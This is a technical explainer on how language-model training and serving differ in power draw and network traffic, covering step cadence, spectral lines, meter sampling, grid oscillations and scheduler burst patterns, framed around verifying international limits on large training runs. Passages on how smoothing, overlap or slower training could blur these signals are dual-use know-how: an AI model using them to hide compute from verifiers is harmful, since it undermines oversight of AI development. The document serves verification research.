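# Iteration Rhythm and Load Variation in Language Model Training and Serving

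## What repeats in training and in serving

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Companies build and run these models on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in an AI data center. Training creates the model by adjusting its parameters, which often number in the hundreds of billions, over weeks of computation on a large body of text. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer users' requests. In both jobs, the chips repeat a short cycle of work, and each cycle is visible in the power they draw and the data they exchange. The cycles differ in length and regularity, and above all in how many chips go through them together.

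The difference between training and serving matters to people who want governments to limit large training runs while leaving existing models in use. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a precedent in proposing that inspectors check chip logs for signs of a forbidden run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Monitoring a chip under that draft starts with determining whether it serves an existing model or trains a new one. In such schemes, an outside verifier checks what the data center's operator runs. A government may guard the operator's code as closely as its weapons,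 so the verifier may not be able to read it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore include sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, among their six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are warier, because training and serving use the same basic arithmetic on a chip. They expect that a well-resourced state could defeat many outside measurements if it accepted training perhaps 20 percent more slowly.

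### The training step

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes one cycle of training, called a training step. Each GPU takes its own share of a small batch of data. In the forward pass, it runs that data through the current model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter it handles would affect the error in those predictions. According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

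At this point the GPUs hold different gradients because they processed different data. An operation called all-reduce sums or averages these gradients over the network and gives every GPU the same result. Each GPU then updates its copy of the parameters, and the next step begins.

The cycle repeats almost exactly because the model and the batch stay the same size, so each step needs about the same arithmetic and sends about the same volume of gradients. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes a step that recurs nearly identically for the length of a run, and Shavit counts thousands or millions of such updates over weeks or months.

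In synchronous training, each GPU needs the combined gradients from all the GPUs before it can update its parameters, so they all wait for the slowest one. The GPUs draw close to their rated power while they compute and can fall close to idle power while they synchronize, so power rises and falls across the whole job at once. Asynchronous methods avoid this wait, but Choukse and colleagues note that they reduce accuracy.

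Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a production cluster of 63 machines and 504 GPUs in which one slow machine holds up the entire job. It also cites figures from clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, where components that slowed down without failing affected 59 percent of large training jobs and delayed those jobs by about 35 percent on average. The pace of a training run is therefore steady but can change with the speed of its slowest machine.

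### The serving iteration

Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt in a single, highly parallel pass. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs of the model.

A serving engine is the software that schedules this work. In one serving iteration, it makes one pass over the current batch of requests and normally produces one new token for each active request. As in training, the same kind of work repeats, but the amount can change at each iteration. Most engines use continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave the batch at every iteration. In *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a 13,000-token prompt arrives while other requests are decoding 48 tokens per iteration.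 If the engine processes the whole prompt in one iteration, that iteration covers more than 270 times as many tokens as the one before it. If the engine caps each iteration at 512 tokens, the same prompt takes 29 iterations.

Prefill and decode also load the chip differently. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80 to 90 percent of a GPU's rated power and decode at 40 to 60 percent. A batch usually mixes the two, and power then depends on the number of active requests and whether the engine is reading a new prompt.

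A popular model runs as many replicas, each a complete running copy of the model on one or more chips. The chips within a replica have to keep pace with one another because each holds part of the model and needs results from the others. Separate replicas answer different users, so they don't need to keep pace with each other. This is the largest structural difference from synchronous training, in which a single job may use tens of thousands of GPUs.

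### From milliseconds to weeks

| What repeats | Time for one cycle | Cycles per second (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving iteration | about 20 to 50 milliseconds | about 20 to 50 |
| Training step | about one second to tens of seconds | about 1 down to a few hundredths |
| Checkpoint | minutes to hours | below about 0.01 |
| Daily rise and fall of user demand | 24 hours | about 0.00001 |

The iteration time in serving follows from how fast users receive text. A service that streams 20 to 50 tokens a second to each user has to finish an iteration every 20 to 50 milliseconds.

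Estimates of the training step's duration vary, partly because the jobs differ. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use a cadence (the rate at which the step repeats) of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses steps of one to ten seconds. Choukse and colleagues, who have production data, report power swings that recur at intervals of about one second to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. Even at its fastest, the usual training step takes more than ten times as long as a serving iteration.

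Checkpoints are saved copies of a partly trained model, from which a run can resume after a failure. Large runs need them because failures can be frequent. Lablup cites 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days Meta spent pretraining Llama 3 405B, or roughly one every three hours. Lablup's own cluster had 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, about one every two and a half hours. Some developers save far more often, and *GoCkpt* (2025) mentions snapshots every ten minutes for Google's PaLM model. A full save can take from seconds to minutes, and the GPUs may sit idle during it.

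Serving load rises and falls with user activity over the day, a pattern known as the diurnal cycle. A training run has no users, so it keeps the same pace day and night until it finishes or something breaks.

### Frequency, spectral lines and what a meter can record

Frequency is the number of cycles per second, so a cycle that takes T seconds has a frequency of 1/T. A record of power over time can be written as a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies, and its spectrum gives the strength of each wave. When the power varies in a regular cycle, much of its strength is concentrated at one frequency, forming a narrow peak called a spectral line. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows this in the measured power of a training rack. The deepest dips come about 22 seconds apart, and the spectrum has a prominent peak near 1/22 Hz, or 0.045 Hz. Activity without a regular period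 spreads its strength over a wide range of frequencies.

Measured lines have some width, partly because a record lasting T seconds cannot separate frequencies closer than about 1/T, or 0.003 Hz for a five-minute record. Irregular timing widens them further. Kimpson and colleagues give the width due to random variation in step length as roughly 2πσ²f, where f is the cadence and σ is the typical variation as a fraction of the step. For a one-second step that varies by 10 percent, this is 0.063 Hz, about nineteen times the resolution of the five-minute record. Such variation leaves the line centered on the same frequency, but a persistent slowdown, such as when one GPU overheats and all the others wait for it, moves the line to a lower frequency.

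For serving, Kimpson and colleagues model decode power as broadband noise. They reason that each iteration has a cadence, but that constant reshuffling of the batch leaves no characteristic frequency. They inferred this from how serving engines schedule work and did not measure it on a working fleet.

A meter can correctly record only cycles slower than half its sampling rate, because it needs more than two readings per cycle to follow the rise and fall. Faster cycles can appear in the record at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a training line at 0.9 Hz and a meter that takes one reading per second. The power goes through nine tenths of a cycle between readings, so the readings are identical to those from a slow wave of 0.1 Hz.

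Many meters also average power over a short window before reporting it. A window of τ seconds multiplies the amplitude of a cycle of frequency f by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. A quarter-second window leaves 90 percent of a 1 Hz swing, while a one-second window removes it because every window contains one whole cycle.

To capture a training step of one second, the meter has to take more than two readings a second and average each one over well under a second. Serving iterations at 20 to 50 Hz require more than 40 to 100 readings a second. Wilkins and colleagues recorded GPU power four times a second, so their traces can't show changes faster than 2 Hz. That is enough to follow requests as they arrive and finish, but far too slow to pick out single iterations.

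### How swings add up

A facility meter, which sits on the power supply of a whole data center, records only the sum of what all the chips draw. The size of the swings in that sum depends on whether the chips' power draws rise and fall together.

Suppose the power draw of each of N GPUs typically swings by one unit around its average. If the GPUs all rise and fall together, the swings add directly and the total swings by N units, which is called a coherent sum. If they swing independently, some rise while others fall, and most of the movement cancels. Variances (the squares of the typical swings) add for independent quantities, so the total has a variance of N and a typical swing of √N units. This is called an incoherent sum.

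Serving falls between the two cases. With M replicas of G GPUs each, the swings add coherently within a replica, to G units, and incoherently across replicas, which multiplies the result by √M. The total is G√M, or N/√M, where N = GM is the number of GPUs.

With 100,000 GPUs in one synchronous job, the swing is 100,000 units. With the same GPUs in 1,000 independent replicas of 100, it is 100 × √1,000, or about 3,160 units, roughly 32 times less. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* provides numbers for converting this to watts. An NVIDIA H100 GPU that alternates between 700 watts and about 100 watts, behind a power supply with 90 percent efficiency, produces a 667-watt swing at the grid. If computing takes up 80 percent of the step, the part of that swing at the step frequency has an amplitude of 249 watts. The total is 24.9 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs in lockstep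 and about 0.8 megawatts for the 1,000 independent replicas. This comparison isolates the effect of timing by assuming the same swing per GPU in both arrangements. A busy serving GPU does not normally drop to idle at every iteration, so the real gap should be wider.

The square-root rule holds only if the replicas are independent. Li and colleagues tested this by building 10,000 virtual servers from 100 recorded runs of a real one and making some of them share the same timing. They measured the 99th percentile of changes in fleet power over 30-second windows. Compared with fully independent servers, this value doubled when 1 percent of the servers were synchronized, grew 32-fold at 20 percent, and grew about 158-fold when all of them were. The rule predicts a factor of √10,000, or 100, for full synchronization. The excess probably comes from rare large jumps in single servers, which have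 less effect on the total when the servers are independent.

The first version of the same paper contained a false ramp of up to 2.9 megawatts per minute, about as large as the 2 to 4 megawatts per minute it was meant to measure. Every recorded run began with about five seconds of rising power, from roughly 300 to 410 watts. The method of drawing random pieces from the recordings left those rises partly lined up across the fleet, so they added together. The revised version discards the first eight seconds of each recording.

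Daily demand also makes the load on many servers rise and fall together. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site of 240 servers and found that the variation in power, relative to the average, fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the site. If the servers had varied independently, it would have fallen to about 0.04. Much of the remaining variation is plausibly due to the daily cycle, which dominates their site-level curve and would not average out with more replicas. Li and colleagues point out that traffic surges and the transfer of load after a failure can also affect many servers at once.

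Separate training runs in one building each have their own cadence, and so their own spectral line, and nothing in the training step forces two runs to synchronize. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* rules out the grid's frequency as a link between them, because clocks on the chips set the pace of the work. It instead examines a shared power cap as a possible link, since the cap can slow one run's chips when another run draws a lot of power.

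## A large training job on the power meter

Synchronous training makes the power draw of thousands of GPUs rise and fall together, so one large run should produce a strong spectral line in a facility meter's readings. The line's strength depends on how far each GPU's power falls while it waits for the others and on how much of each step it spends waiting. To recognize the run from week to week, a verifier also needs the line to stay near the same frequency.

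### The published trace

The best-known public power recording of a large training job comes from Choukse and colleagues and covers racks of DGX H100 servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The power alternates between close to each GPU's 700-watt rating during computing and close to its idle draw of about 100 watts during synchronization. Data center GPUs can also exceed their rated power for up to about 50 milliseconds, but the rack's power supplies normally keep those peaks from reaching the rest of the building.

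Most of the energy in the trace's spectrum lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The swings that Choukse and colleagues describe recur about once a second at the fastest, so the energy above 1 Hz is probably mostly harmonics, which are waves at whole-number multiples of the swings' frequency. Any repeating pattern that isn't a sine wave has them. Some training software overlaps communication with computing to shorten the wait, but according to the same paper, most jobs that split their data across GPUs still have a significant synchronization at the end of each step. Overlap therefore shortens the dip in power without removing it.

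Much of the later literature relies on this one recording. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* bases its load model on it, and *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (Yan, Joswig-Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its representative example. Other recordings are scarce. In a webinar Q&A on grid sensors published by the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI, 2026), one attendee remarked that very few public load profiles come from actual facilities rather than test rigs. Because these papers share one recording, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

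Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models separately describes tens of thousands of GPUs changing their power at the same moment, which shifted the site's load by on the order of tens of megawatts. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025), which quotes this passage, puts Meta's cluster at 24,000 H100 GPUs. If all of them fell from rated to idle power, the load would drop by about 16 megawatts, which fits Meta's description.

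### From the swing to the spectral line

Each H100 that falls from rated to idle power cuts the site's draw by 667 watts, so 100,000 GPUs switching together produce a swing of 66.7 megawatts. The computing load is 77.8 megawatts while the GPUs compute and 11.1 megawatts while they synchronize.

The spectral line at the cadence is smaller than the full swing because the spectrum splits the power curve into an average level, a wave at the cadence and a series of harmonics. To find the size of each part, the pre-dispatch paper treats the power as a square wave that is at its upper level for a fraction d of each step, called the duty cycle, and at its lower level for the rest.

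The amplitude of the wave at the cadence comes from multiplying the power curve by a cosine of the same frequency, averaging the product over one step and doubling it. The constant lower level contributes nothing, since a cosine averages to zero over a whole cycle. Only the extra power during the compute phase remains. If ΔP is the full swing, T is the length of the step and the compute phase runs from −dT/2 to dT/2, the amplitude is:

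ΔP₁ = (2/T) ∫ ΔP cos(2πt/T) dt = (2ΔP/π) sin(πd)

With a swing of 66.7 megawatts and a duty cycle of 0.8, sin(0.8π) is 0.588 and the amplitude is 0.637 × 0.588 × 66.7, or 24.9 megawatts. Amplitude is the wave's height above its midpoint, so the wave covers about 50 megawatts from trough to crest. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, write the formula with half the swing and a factor of 4 in place of 2, which gives the same result.

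The harmonic at n times the cadence has an amplitude of (2ΔP/πn)|sin(nπd)|. For the same 100,000 GPUs and a step of two seconds, the formula gives these amplitudes in megawatts:

| Frequency | Compute fills 50% of the step | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz (the cadence) | 42.4 | 24.9 | 13.1 |
| 1.0 Hz | 0 | 20.2 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 Hz | 14.1 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| 2.0 Hz | 0 | 6.2 | 10.1 |
| 2.5 Hz | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |

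The line at the cadence is strongest when the GPUs compute for half the step and wait for the rest. The pre-dispatch paper notes that some mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks, can spend more than half of each step communicating. A job that waits for only a tenth of the step has a weak line at the cadence and several harmonics of similar strength. These harmonics also fit the trace's spectrum, since a job with a two-second step would have lines throughout the range up to 3 Hz.

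Real lines should be weaker than the table suggests. Power during synchronization stays somewhat above idle, small differences in step length spread each line over a range of frequencies, and power smoothing rounds off the transitions. If the GPUs fell only to half their rated power, the line for a duty cycle of 0.8 would drop from 24.9 to 14.6 megawatts. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) accordingly models the load as periodic with random variation instead of as a perfect square wave. A facility meter also records cooling, processors and other equipment whose power does not follow the step. This extra load leaves the line's height in megawatts unchanged but makes it a smaller share of the reading.

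On a meter that averages over a minute or more, the same job's power looks almost flat, at about 64 megawatts for the GPUs in this example. *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (Li, Mughees and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of peak to average power close to 1 for sites with long training jobs, compared with 1.5 to 2 for conventional data centers. The square wave's ratio is 1.2 if the peak is the power drawn during compute phases, and close to 1 after averaging.

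### Two rhythms in later traces

Traces published since the Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA paper have more varied shapes. Krajacic and colleagues show three from real AI training loads. The first has long periods of high power with short dips for synchronization. The second has bursts of computing that alternate with short idle intervals. The third is close to a square wave, which they model as moving between 50 and 100 percent of rated load once a second. They also cite reports of swings from 10 to 100 percent, and of frequencies from 0.05 to 1 Hz.

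Some training loads have a second, faster rhythm. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reproduces a load profile of a working AI data center from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The step length sets the frequency of a slow variation, usually between 0.1 and 1 Hz. Changes in the work inside the compute phase add faster fluctuations, which may extend from 5 to 59 Hz. The utility American Electric Power has reported similar profiles. Krajacic and colleagues put the fast part at 5 to 30 Hz and call the combination bi-periodic.

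The fast rhythm overlaps with the 20 to 50 Hz of serving iterations, so power variation at 25 Hz could come from either training or serving, and a verifier could not use it alone as evidence of serving. The slow rhythm is more distinctive because tens of thousands of GPUs pause together every second or every ten seconds, and serving iterations have no comparable pause.

### Oscillations that reached the grid

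The most detailed public account of a cycling data center load comes from the utility that supplies it. In July 2025, engineers at Dominion Energy in Virginia noticed swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line just after another line went out of service. The swings looked like grid instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced them to a 100-megawatt data center using synchrophasors, sensors that report voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps.

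The spectrum had peaks at 0.40 Hz and its harmonics. By comparing how strongly each line and load took part in the swing, the engineers narrowed the source to one of the data center's two supply connections. They then confirmed that the swing started in the load by checking whether changes in power were driving changes in voltage. Records from the whole day showed the same frequencies before the outage. The data center's cycling had happened to pause shortly before the outage, so its return looked like a response. The outage had only redirected the flow onto a line where the swing was more noticeable.

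Roughly 15,000 to 22,000 H100 GPUs falling from rated to idle power would produce a swing of 10 to 15 megawatts. The frequency and the strong harmonics also fit training. But Mishra and colleagues don't identify what the data center was running, so the link to training is an inference.

Few other events support even that inference. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviewed 160 documents and cataloged 19 entries of field evidence on how large computing loads behave. Most concern loads that disconnected after a fault. The 0.40 Hz case at Dominion is the only oscillation in the catalog that came from the computing work.

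Grid operators cite other oscillations when they discuss AI training. In *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, a presentation for ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, Zhang and Rose (2026) say that such events have occurred in the field and list several. One occurred at 23 Hz in Texas in 2024, but according to Chatterjee and colleagues the load was a cryptocurrency mine. Another occurred at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz at Dominion. Cheerla reports that it lasted about two hours and that the data center's owner traced it to the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that protect servers from outages. Neither event is evidence of a training cadence, and both frequencies are well above the usual range for a training cadence.

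The Texas event also shows that a verifier relying on a slow sensor can get both the frequency and the size of an oscillation wrong. Synchrophasors reporting 30 times a second indicated an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 megawatts. A recorder at the same place, which took 20 samples in every cycle of the grid's 60 Hz supply, measured the true values, about 23 Hz and 50 megawatts. For a training step of one second or longer, 30 reports a second are ample. The Dominion engineers used that rate for shorter windows. For the full year they used coarser data, which still captured most of the slow cycling.

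How far away an outside observer could detect a swing depends on its size and on the grid. In the Dominion case, the swing spread over so many lines that the nearest power plant, a 700-megawatt one, showed no effect. According to the pre-dispatch paper, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused a 200-megawatt oscillation at 0.25 Hz in 2019, which reached New England at 50 megawatts and lasted 18 minutes. A periodic load can have a similar effect if its frequency is close to one of the grid's natural frequencies. Some utilities have therefore set limits. Cheerla describes a Southern Company cap of 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, checked in bands 0.1 Hz wide. The 24.9-megawatt line would exceed that cap, so a large cluster in that area would need some power smoothing.

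### How long one cadence lasts

Work on training loads often assumes that the cadence hardly changes during a run. The pre-dispatch paper bases this assumption on an earlier publication and does not measure the cadence. The strongest public test is again the Dominion record, which covers about a year from June 2024, when the supply connection went into service.

The data center's load showed several patterns during that year, each lasting at least several days. A 0.7 Hz cadence dominated from mid-June to early September 2024 and did not recur. The most common cadence over the year was 0.2 Hz. The 0.4 Hz pattern that prompted the study appeared only after nearly a year. The peaks of the 0.2 Hz pattern kept changing frequency in December 2024 but stayed constant in 2025.

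The eleven weeks at 0.7 Hz could come from a single long run or a succession of runs with the same settings. The switches between patterns could come from new jobs, since a different model or batch size changes the length of the step. The shifting peaks of December are harder to explain with a fixed training step. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the load has no single normal pattern to use as a baseline, and Zhang and Rose warn that load variations can change with software. The evidence supports the view that a site's frequency can hold for weeks, but a verifier could not expect it to be the same a year later.

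The cadence drifts even within one run. Meta reported that the throughput of its Llama 3 405B run varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds. For a job with a two-second step, this moves the line by 0.005 to 0.01 Hz. If the length of individual steps varies randomly by 10 percent, the width formula of Kimpson and colleagues gives a line about 0.03 Hz wide, so the daily drift hardly matters. If step length varies by only 2 percent, the line is about 0.001 Hz wide, which is narrower than the drift, and a detector that averaged a full day of data would spread the run's energy over several times the line's natural width.

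A slow or degraded chip can move the line much further. In Lablup's figures, affected jobs were delayed by about 35 percent on average. If all of that came from longer steps, a cadence of 0.5 Hz would fall to 0.37 Hz, a shift about 40 times the smallest change a five-minute record can resolve. The line could also grow stronger. The healthy GPUs would finish computing in the usual time and then wait longer, so computing would fill only 59 percent of their step instead of 80 percent. Under the square-wave model, the line from 100,000 GPUs would rise from 24.9 to about 41 megawatts. This assumes that GPUs waiting for a slow chip drop to idle power, which may not hold for every kind of delay. The line would return to its old position once the operator repaired or removed the faulty part.

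Brief delays have less effect. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, network problems in clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs can leave the chips idle for up to a few seconds during an all-reduce. A single delay postpones every later step by the same amount, but the steps continue at their former pace. The line stays at the same frequency but widens if such delays are common.

### Checkpoints, failures and restarts

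Checkpoints briefly stop the cycle, but Choukse and colleagues publish no separate measurement of the resulting dip in power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that a checkpoint typically lasts a few milliseconds, far less than the seconds or minutes that a full save can take. The shorter figure may cover only the pause in training, since a job can quickly copy its state to nearby memory and resume while slower storage receives the data. A pause of a few milliseconds would not show up on an ordinary facility meter.

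A longer pause would stand out on the meter. During normal training, each GPU already falls to low power in every step, so a checkpoint dip differs from the others only in how long it lasts. If 100,000 GPUs stopped for 30 seconds, a meter that reports one-minute averages would record a fall from about 64 to 38 megawatts, even though it is too slow to register individual steps.

Checkpoints produce a much weaker signal in the spectrum. If the same 30-second pause occurred every two and a half hours, the interval in Lablup's cluster, its spectral line would have an amplitude of only about 0.4 megawatts, because the job is paused for so little of the time. An observer would find these pauses more easily by looking for individual dips and the intervals between them. Each pause also delays later steps without changing their frequency.

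A failure produces a similar drop that lasts until the operator restarts the job. Li, Mughees and colleagues found that training can then go from a cold start to a peak load of tens of megawatts almost at once. The Llama 3 405B run was interrupted roughly once every three hours, which would have divided its power record into many stretches. At two seconds per step, a three-hour stretch still contains about 5,400 steps, which is plenty to establish a frequency.

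After a restart with the same model, batch and number of GPUs, the line should return to about the same frequency. The steps do not stay in phase with those before the failure, so an analysis that requires continuous phase has to start again. If the operator resumes with a different number of GPUs, the step length may change, which would move the line to a new frequency.

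## A training job on the cluster network

GPUs in a synchronous training job exchange gradients while they wait for one another, so network traffic tends to rise as power falls. Both patterns repeat once per training step. An observer can learn more from the traffic than from a facility meter, because each network port counts the bytes it carries, and the observer can see from these counts which servers are busy at the same time.

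Short, fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink connect the GPUs within a server or rack, and a slower network of cables and switches connects the racks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes racks in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs and gives each one about 18 times the bandwidth it has to GPUs in other racks. Pretraining that model used 6,144 GPUs, or about 85 racks, so part of each step's data had to cross the network between racks.

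### The size and timing of the bursts

In 2024, Alibaba described HPN, a network it built for training language models. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of a talk on the design, contrasts training traffic with that of ordinary cloud computing. Cloud computing generates millions of small flows (streams of data from one machine to another), typically below 10 gigabits per second. Training generates only a few flows per server, but they come in periodic bursts that can reach 400 gigabits per second.

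*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that in production jobs with 128 GPUs, each GPU used an average of four connections for all-reduce and similar operations, and 15 for all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU in a group sends data to every other. A server with eight GPUs therefore has 32 to 120 connections. The flows switch on and off over milliseconds, and a single flow can fill its port. Jobs of this size don't include language models, but Meta's engineers consider the figures relevant to them because even a job with tens of thousands of GPUs splits its exchanges into groups of hundreds at most.

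The bursts can take up much of a step. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied production traces of five models trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20 percent of each step for one model and up to 55 percent for another. In a two-second step, that would be up to 0.4 and 1.1 seconds of traffic.

That traffic comes in separate blocks. The same researchers recorded what one GPU sent while training a model with 145 billion parameters. The training software splits each batch into micro-batches, and the GPU sends one block of data per micro-batch in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. With eight micro-batches and a two-second step, the GPU would send 16 blocks per step, or about eight a second. A fast counter would then show a rhythm near 8 Hz on top of the 0.5 Hz cadence. That is within the 5 to 30 Hz range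 of the faster fluctuations in some power records, which may have the same cause.

The operations within a training step are highly repetitive. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) traced a training step of Llama 8B, a small language model from Meta. Each GPU took part in 202 collective operations, which are group exchanges such as all-reduce. Only 15 were distinct, and the rest repeated them with the same data size and the same route between GPUs.

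The length of the gradient burst depends on the size of the model. In the common ring form of all-reduce among d GPUs, each GPU sends N × b × 2(d−1)/d bytes, where N is the number of parameters it handles and b is the number of bytes per parameter. One of Li and Liu's test models had 39 billion parameters on 64 GPUs. Each GPU handled a sixteenth of the parameters and combined its gradients with those of three other GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, each GPU sends 7.3 gigabytes. If that exchange crossed the network through a 400-gigabit port, it would take 0.15 seconds at full speed.

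How much of this a counter records depends on how often someone reads it. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) report in *SAKURAONE* on a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that continued training two open models with about 70 billion parameters. They read the byte counters on the servers' network ports about once a minute. The busiest port in a 512-GPU job averaged 22.6 gigabytes per second over its peak minute, against a nominal 100. A port that ran at full speed for a little under a quarter of that minute and was idle otherwise would give the same reading. The researchers note that their counters smooth out bursts shorter than a second.

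Such averages hide short bursts of traffic. For *ResNet-50*, an image-recognition model, *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) reports peaks of more than 60 times the mean over intervals as long as five milliseconds. As with power, more than two readings per step are enough for a verifier who only wants the cadence.

### Fitting two jobs around a circle

Each training step produces much the same traffic as the last, so a scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) can plan around it. When two jobs share a link and their bursts coincide, each gets only part of the bandwidth and both slow down. *CASSINI* (Rajasekaran, Ghobadi and Akella, 2023) avoids this by delaying one job slightly so that its bursts fall in the other's quiet periods.

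To find the delay, their scheduler wraps time around a circle whose circumference is the length of one step, so every step's burst lands on the same arc. For VGG16, another image model, a step lasts 255 milliseconds and the network is quiet for the first 141, so the burst covers the remaining 114 milliseconds, or about 160 degrees. The scheduler overlays the circles of two jobs and rotates one until the arcs no longer overlap.

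Jobs with different step lengths need a larger circle. In one of the paper's examples, job A has a step of 40 milliseconds and job B a step of 60. The combined pattern repeats every 120 milliseconds, the least common multiple of the two, so the scheduler draws both on a circle of 120 units. Suppose that each job fills the link for 10 milliseconds per step. Job A then has three bursts on the circle and job B has two:

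| | Job A's bursts (ms) | Job B's bursts (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Both start together | 0–10, 40–50, 80–90 | 0–10, 60–70 |
| Job A starts 10 ms later | 10–20, 50–60, 90–100 | 0–10, 60–70 |

If the jobs start together, their first bursts collide, and demand is twice the link's capacity for 10 of every 120 milliseconds. The scheduler scores an arrangement as 1 minus the average excess demand, as a fraction of capacity, which gives 1 − 10/120, or about 0.92. Turning job A's circle by 30 degrees delays the job by 10 milliseconds, which removes the collision and raises the score to 1.

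The bursts in this example barely fit without overlapping. The spacing between a burst of job A and a burst of job B can change only in multiples of 20 milliseconds, the greatest common divisor of 40 and 60. Two such jobs can therefore run without overlapping bursts only if their burst lengths add up to 20 milliseconds or less.

Rajasekaran and colleagues tested the idea on 24 servers with 50-gigabit network ports. Two copies of VGG19, a slightly larger relative of VGG16, each got about 22 gigabits per second when they started together. After a shift of 120 milliseconds, each had the whole link during its bursts, and the slowest tenth of steps became about 1.26 times faster. The method does not suit every pair of jobs. For example, the researchers found no perfect shift for VGG19 and the language model BERT.

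The arrangement also depends on both jobs running at the same speed. Two copies of VGG16 on one link would leave only 27 milliseconds free in each step. If one copy ran 1 percent slower, it would slip by 2.55 milliseconds per step, and the bursts would overlap within about ten steps. A scheduler therefore has to keep correcting the shift. Detecting the cadence is easier, because it is visible wherever in the cycle the bursts fall, and a drift of 1 percent barely changes it.

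*Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) also uses this regularity to plan the connections of optical switches, which link parts of a data center by redirecting light. It describes ordinary cloud traffic as predictable in total but random in detail, and training traffic as predictable in both.

### What blurs the bursts

Overlapping communication with computing weakens the on-off pattern. Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026), in *HCCL*, describe MTIA 300, a Meta chip with separate engines that move data while the rest of the chip keeps computing. Exchanges within a rack ran at up to 940 gigabytes per second and slowed the computing by less than 0.5 percent. On such a chip, traffic and power need not alternate. The 7.3-gigabyte exchange could take 0.15 seconds at full speed, or 0.75 seconds at a fifth of that speed, which would make a longer, lower burst. The bursts would still recur regularly because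 the job would still be synchronous. When several GPUs split the arithmetic of one layer, each usually has to wait for the others' results before continuing, so those exchanges can't overlap with computing.

Mixture-of-experts models add traffic that varies with the text. The GPUs make an all-to-all exchange before and after each expert layer, and how much data any two GPUs exchange depends on which experts the tokens need. Li, Liu and colleagues call this traffic semi-predictable. Each expert layer causes four exchanges per batch, and the first determines the other three, which either repeat it or reverse its direction. The exchanges also become more even during training, because the model learns to spread tokens across its experts.

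Simulation gives a rough measure of how much regularity this removes. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) describes a simulator that skips periods when flows hold a steady rate. This made simulation 120 times faster for a conventional language model and 60 times faster for a mixture-of-experts model, with an average error of about 1 percent in how long flows took. So even with expert routing, the traffic is steady most of the time.

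An observer who can see only the switches has more trouble when several jobs share the network. At SAKURAONE, the traffic entering one group of switches from its servers varied between 255 and 627 gigabytes per second within a few seconds. Konishi and colleagues could not attribute this traffic to the 256-GPU job they were studying, because a smaller job was using the same switches. Jobs can also change each other's timing. *Crux* (2024), a study of production training at Alibaba, found that competition between jobs for the network seriously reduced GPU utilization, so some steps took longer than they would have if each job had run alone.

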